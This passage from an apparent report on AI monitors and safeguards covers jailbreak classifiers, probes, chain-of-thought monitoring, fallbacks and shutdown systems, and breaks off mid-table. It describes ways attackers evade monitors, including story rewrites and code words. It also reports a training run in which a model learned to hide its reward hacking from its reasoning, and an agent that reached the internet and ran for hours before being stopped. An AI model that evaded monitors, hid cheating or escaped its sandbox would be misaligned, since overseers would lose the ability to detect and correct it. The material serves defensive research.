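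Dickson's main objection is the one Littlewood and Strigini raised, that a proof covers only a model of the world. His example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to show that certain design flaws wouldn't make the program fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk to software. He also notes that self-driving cars, despite heavy investment, don't come with proofs that they won't crash.

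In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that someone who has a specification, a world model and a verifier still has to convince everyone that the world model is accurate. He would rather spend the time working directly through what could go wrong. He also says that even a small language model is far too large for formal tools to verify, but this matters less here because a gatekeeper can check a model's outputs without analysing its internal workings.

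*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, answers both critics. It replies to Dickson that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, the model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Engineers call this a sound overapproximation. A proof based on such a model could show that a component has at most a 1% chance of overheating. That is weaker than certainty but, if the model is sound, stronger than an estimate from past performance.

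The reply also argues that guarantees can cover short periods. In one version of the Simplex architecture, the verifier needs to show only that the backup could still take over after the next couple of time steps. It repeats this check as the system runs, so it doesn't have to predict the distant future.

These answers are convincing for a chemical plant or a power grid, but less so for conversation. A sound model of a chatbot's readers would have to allow for some reader misusing almost any technical answer, so the verifier would reject most useful answers. It could accept more of them only if the model included reliable facts about who was reading and what they would do. Guarantees that cover only a short period don't help either, because no backup can take over from a person who has already read the advice. The reply claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it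 will succeed or deal with every risk from AI.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has been testing these ideas in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which began in 2024 under Dalrymple. Nora Ammann, its current director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the programme's original aim was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable gatekeepers.

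Two parts of that plan have since changed. ARIA had set aside £18 million to develop specialised AI that could use the programme's mathematical tools, but it cancelled that work and moved the money into the tools themselves. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so quickly that ARIA expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

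ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. It had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than general-purpose chat. The plan assumed that developers might not make the riskiest models openly available, but rapid progress has falsified that assumption, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

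The changes are better evidence about timing and politics than about whether gatekeepers can work. However, Dalrymple has also moved from formal verification to a programme based on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. He explains the move in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Alignment with Awakening* (2026).

Two of the programme's early application projects, both of which began with a defined job, show how much work a boundary can take. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain, then built mathematical models of its processes and identified promising uses of AI. The interviews covered one part of one industry and belong largely to the first of Bloomfield and Rushby's steps. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test systems. In the other project, computer scientists set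 out to produce quantitative guarantees for AI that analyses business processes (University of Oxford, 2025).

ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. Ammann cites an earlier American programme as evidence that this can work. That programme's formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control.

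This work could make the easiest boundaries to check much more dependable. A verified firewall could block every forbidden connection, whatever model was running behind it, but it couldn't detect bad advice in the permitted traffic. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. She also treats how much risk to accept as a social question, and ARIA has sought research on how the people affected could help decide it.

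The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann still lists systems with a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup among the programme's possible applications, but the results ARIA has highlighted so far don't include a frontier model working under a certified gatekeeper.

### Narrowing the use

If a general-purpose model has no environment, a company can give it one. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order one medicine. The hospital uses at most 40 doses a day, deliveries take up to five days, and managers want to keep 100 doses in reserve. A large enough order has to go out by the time stock falls to this level:

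100 + 5 × 40 = 300 doses

If the agent hasn't ordered by then, the monitor can place a standard order. This boundary is similar to the drone's because the state is the stock level, which the hospital can count, and tomorrow's stock is today's stock plus deliveries minus use. The monitor can also limit the agent to approved suppliers and a maximum quantity.

The boundary still depends on assumptions. If an epidemic raised use to 60 doses a day, 300 doses would run out just as the delivery arrived. The hospital could let the agent raise the reorder level when it expected an epidemic, but not lower the level. A bad forecast could then cause waste but not a shortage.

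The agent can take in a wide range of information even if its outputs are narrow. It could read news reports, emails and medical journals to predict demand, as long as it could act only by filling in an order form with a medicine, a quantity and a supplier. Zheng and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for vehicles and robots. They want foundation models to turn sensor data into explicit descriptions of objects and their surroundings, which conventional software can check. The interface should specify the units, the uncertainty and how long each description stays valid, and it should let the model return "unknown". They caution that perception errors can still carry over into these descriptions, so a description can meet the interface's requirements and still be false.

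The hospital's agent could do only what the form allows, so it couldn't ask a supplier about a shortage, suggest a substitute medicine or explain a delay to a doctor. Adding a box for free-text notes would restore some of those abilities, but the agent could then use the box to give the supplier instructions that the monitor hadn't checked. The hospital would have to define a boundary for each extra task or leave that task to a person.

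Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a more abstract version of this trade-off in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability. They show that no system can have all three properties. These definitions are very strict, and the hospital's monitor only has to prevent shortages, which is easier than preventing every false statement. The theorem therefore doesn't show how much less useful a practical boundary would make a system.

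Hatfield-Dodds doubts that narrow systems can replace general ones. He expects machine learning to outperform explicitly written software at the tasks it does best, and he points out that a harmless-looking tool easily becomes an agent if someone repeatedly asks it for the best next action and connects the answers to a robot. That objection is strong against a tool that gives open-ended advice, but weaker against the hospital's agent, because a program that called that agent repeatedly could still only order medicine within the limits. A company therefore gains little by labelling a chatbot as a shopping assistant if it can still write anything.

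Many businesses may accept the loss of generality. Bloomfield and Rushby expect companies to use frontier models for narrow jobs instead of custom-built software, and a regulator could ask those companies for a written boundary. But an approved ordering system wouldn't make the same model safer in a public chatbot. There, the regulator could still cap the model's spending and restrict its access to files and networks, but for harmful advice it would need a monitor that assesses what the text means.

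## How reliable and independent monitors of AI models are

A program can enforce a spending cap by adding up numbers, but a monitor that judges whether a reply would help someone make a nerve agent has to interpret language. Developers of frontier models use machine learning to build such monitors. Like the models they check, these monitors make mistakes that nobody can fully predict, so developers have to measure how often they happen.

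### What each monitor reads

Developers use several types of monitor, often in combination.

| Monitor | What it reads | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The user's request, before the model answers | A harmful request broken into harmless-looking pieces |
| Output classifier | The reply, while the model is writing it | A reply in code words that make sense only next to the request |
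| Activation probe | Numbers inside the model as it processes text | Text unlike the examples used to train the probe |
| Action check | The command, payment or message that an agent proposes | Harm that depends on facts outside the command |
| Reasoning monitor | The notes a model writes while working on a problem | Plans the model doesn't write down |

Most of these monitors give each case a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the system intervenes. A lower threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false alarm rate. A miss rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

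Action checks range from fixed rules, such as the spending cap, to language models that judge whether a command is appropriate. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers monitoring and prevention under the heading "AI Control", separately from its safeguards against misuse by users.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get around this training with specially written prompts called jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a defence that Anthropic built against jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

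The defence starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests and replies, and other programs vary them by translating, rephrasing or adding known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains two classifiers on the examples. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the reply as it appears. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier predicts whether the full reply will be harmful, so the system can cut it off partway.

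Sharma and colleagues tested two versions in different ways. They invited 405 people to attack an early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a strategy that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions did.

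Sharma and colleagues tested the second version, which was meant to be practical, with automated attacks that included new types of jailbreak. The system refused over 95% of the attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. On real traffic, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The classifiers therefore provided most of the protection against these attacks, so the system is a useful test of the strong form of monitor certification.

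The prototype's classifier flagged the harmful replies that one participant elicited, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after each flag. As a result, the participant seemed at first to have beaten the prototype. The error was in the switch that stops output, which engineers can inspect and verify by conventional methods. A regulator could demand a verified switch even if nobody could verify the classifier to the same standard.

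### A cheaper successor

Further testing showed that attackers could get past the older classifiers by scattering a request through a long, harmless text or by having the model answer in code words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's response, an exchange classifier that reads the reply together with the request. It needed about 50% more computing than the older pair, so the researchers looked for a monitor that needed less computing to screen the traffic first.

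They chose a linear probe. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model already computes its activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 46 layers would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

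In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. The table compares this system with the earlier designs. A serious breach is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Serious breaches found | Computing cost compared with the older system | Share of real traffic refused |
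|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain. If the oldest and newest systems were equally secure and breaches were independent, there would still be about a 15% chance that the newest had at most one of the 14 breaches. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

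How much the refusal rate fell depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a drop of more than 80%. But they themselves measured a rate of 0.073% for the older type of system, and from that baseline refusals fell by about a third.

None of the numbers in the table is exactly a miss rate or a false alarm rate. Anthropic got the 0.05% by running the new system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the start of December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so the false alarm rate could be slightly lower. The breach counts include many failed attempts by people who were still looking for a weakness. Once one of them finds a method that works, it may work repeatedly.

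The closest figure to a miss rate comes from a fixed set of about 7,000 attack exchanges. When Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks on their best probe succeeded. A language model judged which replies were harmful, so this figure also depends on that model's accuracy.

### Google's tests on cyberattacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports more conventional error rates. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested monitors that read what users send to the model Gemini 2.5 Flash and look for requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are difficult to identify because security engineers often ask the same questions as attackers.

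The table shows results for three of their monitors. The first is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to classify each request. The second is the probe that the researchers selected for further study, and the third is a basic linear probe that averages its score over the whole request.

| Test requests | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Basic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
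| Ordinary coding | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| **Misses** | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attacks inside very long texts | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Attacks built up over several messages | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

The basic probe missed almost every attack in the long texts because a few harmful sentences barely changed the average over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The selected probe instead scores ten tokens at a time and uses the highest score. Taking the highest score can cause false alarms, because a long text gives the probe many chances to score a harmless passage too high. One of the other designs flagged 82% of the long, harmless texts.

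The basic probe missed about one attack in seven on short requests but became useless on longer texts, even though the attacks were of the same kind. Tests on short requests alone would have missed this failure. A regulator would therefore need separate error rates for each important condition of use, just as an aircraft monitor has to work in all foreseeable operating conditions.

Kramár and colleagues found that the probe they selected cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model monitor. They got their best results by using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination appeared to make fewer errors than either monitor alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in its public Gemini products.

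Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's tests both used text exchanged with a model. They give little idea of how often a monitor would miss a harmful command from an agent, because the danger may depend on something outside the text, such as whether another team still needs a file.

### When one request in a million is harmful

A monitor with low error rates can still stop far more safe requests than harmful ones. Suppose a company receives 1 billion requests, of which one in a million is harmful, and its monitor misses 5% of harmful requests and wrongly stops 0.1% of safe ones. These rates are similar to some that developers report. The monitor would stop 950 harmful requests and about 1 million safe ones.

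| | Harmful requests | Safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Stopped | 950 | About 1,000,000 |
| Allowed | 50 | About 999,000,000 |

The monitor lets 50 harmful requests through and stops about 1 million safe ones. About one in 1,050 of the requests it stops is harmful. For half of them to be harmful, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate to about one in a million safe requests.

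Suppose the company could reduce the miss rate to 1% by lowering the threshold, but this would double the false alarm rate. The monitor would stop 40 more harmful requests and another million safe ones, or 25,000 safe requests for each extra harmful one. That might be worthwhile if the harmful requests could help someone start an epidemic, but not if they were for pirated films. Brat and Pai similarly suggest that aircraft monitors may cause more false alarms where the safety stakes are higher.

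Developers make this trade-off when they choose a threshold. Kramár and colleagues gave the false alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times as much weight as the miss rate. But harmful requests are so rare that, with the numbers in this example, one missed attack would still count as much as 100,000 interrupted safe requests. A regulator that set a maximum miss rate or false alarm rate would make the same kind of judgement for everyone.

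An average false alarm rate also doesn't show which users get the most false alarms. In Google DeepMind's tests, the selected probe stopped 0.7% of ordinary coding requests but 6.7% of harmless security questions. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their classifiers did. A monitor that rarely interrupts most users could still interrupt a security engineer or a chemist several times a week.

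Because harm is rare, the false alarm rate is also easier to measure than the miss rate. A developer can estimate the false alarm rate from ordinary traffic, because almost everything the monitor flags is safe. To measure the miss rate the same way, the developer would have to find the 50 harmful requests among the 999 million that the monitor allowed. Developers therefore use staged attacks, and the result depends on who designs the attacks and how hard they try.

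### Attackers who adapt

If people attacking an AI model find a type of request that the monitor misses, they will send more requests of that type, so the miss rate in earlier tests will no longer apply. Aircraft engineers don't have this problem when they estimate how often a sensor will ice over, because nobody is deliberately exploiting the sensor's weak points.

Evading a monitor can take little effort. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite each attack as part of a story, and checked that the rewritten request still drew a harmful response. The selected probe's miss rate rose from 8.6% to 42.5%. The researchers had also tried a more elaborate method, in which an attacking model used feedback to refine its attempts, but it wasn't much better than a single rewrite.

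This result also bears on whether a regulator could estimate risk by multiplying the model's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate. The monitor matters most when the model's own training has failed to stop a harmful reply. The story test was meant to include only such cases, and the probe missed a far larger share of them than of short attacks in general. The rewriting may have caused much of the increase by itself, but a calculation using the 8.6% miss rate would badly underestimate the danger either way.

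Attackers can also share what they find. In the earlier example, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 harmful requests use a jailbreak that always works, copied from an online forum. The monitor still misses 5% of the other 900, so 145 harmful requests get through instead of 50. Its miss rate on the original test would still be 5%.

Some attacks that get past classifiers also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks that scrambled the request and the reply. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. A would-be weapon maker who used these attacks would therefore get much worse advice. But the difference between the two results suggests that a better attack might preserve more of the model's ability.

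Test results also depend on the testers' skill. People in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme found some with considerable effort and automated tools. Testers attacked the later system with a probe for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and the one serious breach took 30 hours to find. This is good evidence that casual users will fail, but weaker evidence about a well-funded group that can spend months on the problem.

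Error rates measured in ordinary use would be unreliable if users, or the model itself, tried to evade the monitor. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks by users, and cite research arguing that doing so may be impossible. If that is right, a regulator shouldn't treat a monitor's miss rate as fixed, because it would depend on the attacks and defenses in use at the time of the test.

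### Whether a learned monitor is simple

Anthropic's classifiers are smaller than the models they guard and have a narrower job, which partly meets Brat and Pai's call for simplicity. But Claude Haiku 4.5, though simpler than a frontier model, is still too complex for anyone to confirm by inspection that it will recognise every forbidden reply.

A linear probe seems more promising. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, the model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, so the probe has about 188,000 weights, and it only multiplies and adds. Engineers could verify that a program does this calculation correctly, but they still couldn't show that a high total means the text is harmful. That depends on what the activations represent, and the guarded model that produces them is much more complex than the probe.

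The constitution is the easiest part for people to understand. A regulator could read it, argue about it and require changes, and Sharma and colleagues point out that it makes the classifiers' intended behaviour clear. But the classifiers learn from examples based on the rules and don't apply the rules directly, so approving the constitution would not show how well the classifiers follow it.

The same training method can produce monitors of different quality. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points, and performance varied substantially between versions. They kept the version that did best on a separate set of requests. A regulator would therefore have to approve a particular trained monitor, not just the training method.

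*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) tested language models as judges of legal compliance, a task closer to what a regulator might want. Four small models answered checklists about 49 pairs of requests and replies, covering matters such as data protection and the EU's AI Act. They agreed with the reference answers between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions reduced agreement by as much as 25 percentage points. These models were small enough to run on a laptop, so a frontier model would probably do much better, but sensitivity to order is a type of error that a fixed rule, such as a spending cap, wouldn't make.

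These monitors are known to have missed some cases, so the argument for a "possibly perfect" monitor doesn't apply to them. Regulators would have to base any credit for these monitors on measured error rates.

### Whether it is independent of the model

Brat and Pai recommend that a monitor be independent of the system it watches "to the extent possible". Like the conventional aviation rules, they don't allow the two to share a cause of failure.

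A probe depends on the model it guards about as much as a monitor can, because its only inputs are that model's activations. If a jailbreak changes how the model represents a dangerous request, it also changes the probe's inputs. A probe is also specific to one model. Anthropic's final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses that model's activations, so a company that replaced the model would have to train and test a new probe. This rules out the main attraction of the strong form of the proposal.

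Separate classifiers can stay in place when the model changes, but they are often built from the same model or a related one. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models to guard other Claude models. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the guarded model and one of the monitors. A model and a monitor this closely related may well have learned the same misconceptions, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes in geometry.

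Some evidence suggests that language models rate text too favourably when a related model wrote it. Dussert cites a study by Xu and colleagues of 2,245 profiles in 24 occupations, in which models that assessed job applications favoured those written by a model from their own family. The bias ranged from 67% to 82%, depending on the model. Preferring a familiar writing style in a job application is different from overlooking a dangerous reply, so the study is a reason to test monitors for this bias but doesn't prove that they have it.

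Cunningham and colleagues come closest to measuring independence. They compared how different monitors ranked the same attacks, and the probe's rankings agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

The probe, which monitors the model from inside, surprisingly adds more than a second monitor outside it. This is probably because two classifiers that read the same text pick up the same clues, while the probe has access to different ones. A probe can therefore complement other monitors well even if it is not very independent of the model.

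Lower correlation doesn't justify multiplying miss rates. The probe and the classifiers learned from the same examples, and a classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4 supplied the probe's training labels. If the constitution left out a dangerous technique, all of them might miss it. A regulator could avoid guessing how much the monitors have in common by testing the model and all its monitors together, as Anthropic's red-teamers did, and giving credit only for the combined result. But that result would apply to only one combination of model and monitors, so the regulator would be back to the weak form.

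### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, known as a chain of thought, can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. For example, an agent might write that it intends to alter a test instead of fixing the program, and a monitor could then stop it.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) identifies two main ways chain-of-thought monitoring could fail. The model might reason without writing anything down, or it might write in a form that hides the meaning. The proposal can tolerate hidden reasoning on harmless tasks, as long as the monitor can see the reasoning that a dangerous task would need, so the text doesn't have to be a complete and accurate record of how the model thinks.

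Developers have begun to measure whether this condition holds. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge whether a person could follow a model's written reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several frontier models scored highly on difficult tasks. But the method measures how models reason by default, and Emmons and colleagues say it can't replace tests of models that try to evade monitoring.

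A high score may not last, because a new model design can move reasoning out of the text. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the usual step-by-step sequence. A model's text may give a monitor less information as the model becomes able to do more of its reasoning this way.

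Training can also change what a model writes. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described an accident at Google. During a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning by mistake. The shortcuts were a form of cheating, or reward hacking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report:

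| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with cheating in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of cheating in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model learned to mention its cheating less often without learning to cheat less. At the start, about 11 of every 100 cheats went unmentioned. If the signs of cheating rose in proportion to the number of cheats, there would be 126 cheats by the end for every 100 at the start, with about 46 unmentioned, so hidden cheating would have roughly quadrupled.

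A monitor that relied only on the model admitting to a cheat would have missed at least 11.2% of cases at the start of the run and 36.4% at the end, even if it caught every admission. Developers might also have seen fewer alarms and concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept writing about cheating at roughly the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the drop in admissions. The experiment was small and didn't contribute to any model that Google released, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

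A model's written reasoning has no guarantee comparable to the signed sensor readings in the MIT car design. The model being monitored produces the evidence itself, and its training affects how truthful that evidence is.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish evidence on whether chain-of-thought monitoring works. It describes five conditions that must all hold for the monitoring to work and suggests an indicator for each, so that an outsider could see which condition failed first. Developers would choose their own measurements, which allows methods to improve but means that two companies' figures might not be comparable.

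Some relevant facts may also emerge only after a model is released. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model hide a plan. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test that revealed it didn't exist yet. A regulator that had given credit for a reasoning monitor on that model would have needed the power to reconsider that decision.

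## Fallbacks, and uses of a model that no monitor covers

A drone can brake to a hover when its monitor intervenes, but a general-purpose AI model has no single fallback that is safe in most situations, so developers use several.

| Fallback | State it leaves behind | When it takes effect | Cost to a legitimate user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A chat much as it was, or an agent's task unfinished | Before or during the reply | No answer |
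| Weaker model | An answer, or a task in the hands of a different model | Before or during the reply | A less capable answer |
| Human approval | An action on hold | Before the action | Delay and attention |
| Halting a job | No new model output, but earlier actions remain | Seconds after the decision, which may take hours | Loss of the whole job |

### Refusing a request

A refusal usually leaves a chat user no worse off than before they asked. It can be a fixed message, so engineers can verify it completely. But the monitor has to act early enough, because the user can keep any text that appears before it blocks the reply.

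Refusals can still do harm. A parent whose child has swallowed drain cleaner needs an answer, and a filter for dangerous chemistry might block the question. Stopping an agent can do harm by leaving a task unfinished. Suppose an agent is moving a clinic's patient records to a new database and deleting the old copies as it goes. If the monitor stops it halfway, doctors will find some records in one system and some in the other.

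Engineers can avoid this by having the agent prepare its changes as a draft, which a separate program then applies all at once or not at all. If the agent stops early, the old records remain intact. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a protocol for agents that includes such "draft-first writes". The method works for databases and files, but an agent can't take back an email or a payment as easily.

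### Passing the request to a weaker model

Anthropic used a less disruptive fallback when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Classifiers screen for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers any request they flag, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

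Because users still get an answer, false alarms inconvenience them less, so the developer can set a lower threshold and miss fewer dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately made these classifiers cautious and sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. Customers would have found it much harder to accept outright refusals in up to one session in 20.

*Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 with this fallback scored four points above Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The fallback probably reduces performance more in the flagged fields, where Anthropic considered Fable 5's extra ability dangerous. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* advises against using the model for professional biology research or drug development.

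The FAA asks why a backup isn't the primary system. Opus 4.8 is the backup because it is less capable, but it doesn't guarantee safety either. It is another large learned model, and the argument for letting it answer depends on tests of its abilities and on its own safeguards, which may block the request again. A regulator using the strong form of monitor certification could therefore skip evaluating Fable 5 only by relying on an evaluation of Opus 4.8.

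The switch can also happen in the middle of a task. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a web page can trigger them even if the user asked for nothing dangerous. An agent halfway through rewriting a large program might then hand the work to a model that can't finish it. Brat and Pai want engineers to verify a fallback from every state in which it might take over, but a half-written program can be in too many states to check them all.

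After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back. Users can also turn off automatic switching, and then a flagged request pauses the conversation. Companies that connect their own software to Fable 5 have to set up a fallback themselves, or a flagged request stops. The customer's software then determines what happens to the unfinished task, so a regulator couldn't approve the fallback by examining only Anthropic's part.

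### Waiting for a person

A monitor can also hold an action until a person approves it. OpenAI generally requires this kind of check when its staff use Codex, its coding agent. A tool called Auto-Review looks for risky operations and sends them back to the employee, according to a summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The check always comes before the action, but the delay can cause problems. If an agent takes 1,000 actions overnight and the monitor flags 1% of them, someone has to answer ten questions during the night, or the agent may stop at the first one and wait until morning. The wait hardly matters for a software update, but it could matter for an urgent order of medicine.

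Reviewers also make mistakes. Nearly everything a monitor flags may be harmless, as in the earlier example of a billion requests. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless actions in a row may then approve a dangerous one out of habit. Human approval is more reliable for rare actions that the reviewer understands, such as an unusually large payment.

### Halting a job

OpenAI built a central system to stop jobs on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between a decision to intervene and the end of the model's output. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how a stop works:

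1. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
2. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

OpenAI is working to shorten the delay, which occurs because the software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions. The stop doesn't depend on how a researcher has written the program that runs the job. If Control Room fails, the software rejects all requests from frontier research jobs, so the failure can't leave a model running without a way to stop it.

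However, the decision to stop may take much longer than 35 seconds. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be cut off from the internet during training sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the agent ran for 2.5 hours before it was stopped (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

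A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. If both steps took the full time, the final 35 seconds would be about 1% of the delay. An agent that acted every five seconds could take about 720 actions in that hour and seven in the final 35 seconds.

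OpenAI has since made some stops automatic. If its monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the training job halts without a person's approval. False alarms are tolerable because stopping a training job usually wastes only time and computing.

A halt also doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending a message, and a program it has started on another computer may keep running. Stopping can be the more dangerous choice, as pulling over was in the Cruise collision. Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs, while OpenAI's customer services have separate shutdown procedures.

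A company can also shut down a whole service. In June 2026, after a US government directive, Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5, launched days earlier, and to the related Claude Mythos 5. A regulator can therefore have a hosted model switched off, but every legitimate user loses it too. Customers who depend on the model need a fallback that doesn't rely on it.

### Who could enforce a monitor

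A fallback helps only where a monitor can trigger it. Wan and colleagues' guarantee holds only if no action bypasses the monitor, but a general-purpose model can run on many organisations' computers.

Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 ways to govern AI models while they are in use. Monitoring mechanisms record what a system does, verification mechanisms show whether those records can be trusted, and enforcement mechanisms limit what the system can do. Ansari finds, based on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, that the technology underlying 15 of the 20 is already in commercial use. These 15 include logs that link requests to accounts, output filters, limits on an agent's tools and ways to suspend a customer.

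A mechanism that is available may still fail against a determined opponent. Ansari rates each one against several kinds of adversary:

| Adversary | Mechanisms rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| User with few resources | 13 |
| User with moderate resources | 6 |
| User with state-level resources | 3 |
| State-level organisation that runs the model itself | 0 |

These ratings are judgements, not test results. A second rater checked seven of the technical-readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five. But the last row is easy to explain, because whoever runs the model can usually remove or bypass its monitor.

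| Where the model runs | Who could enforce a monitor | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
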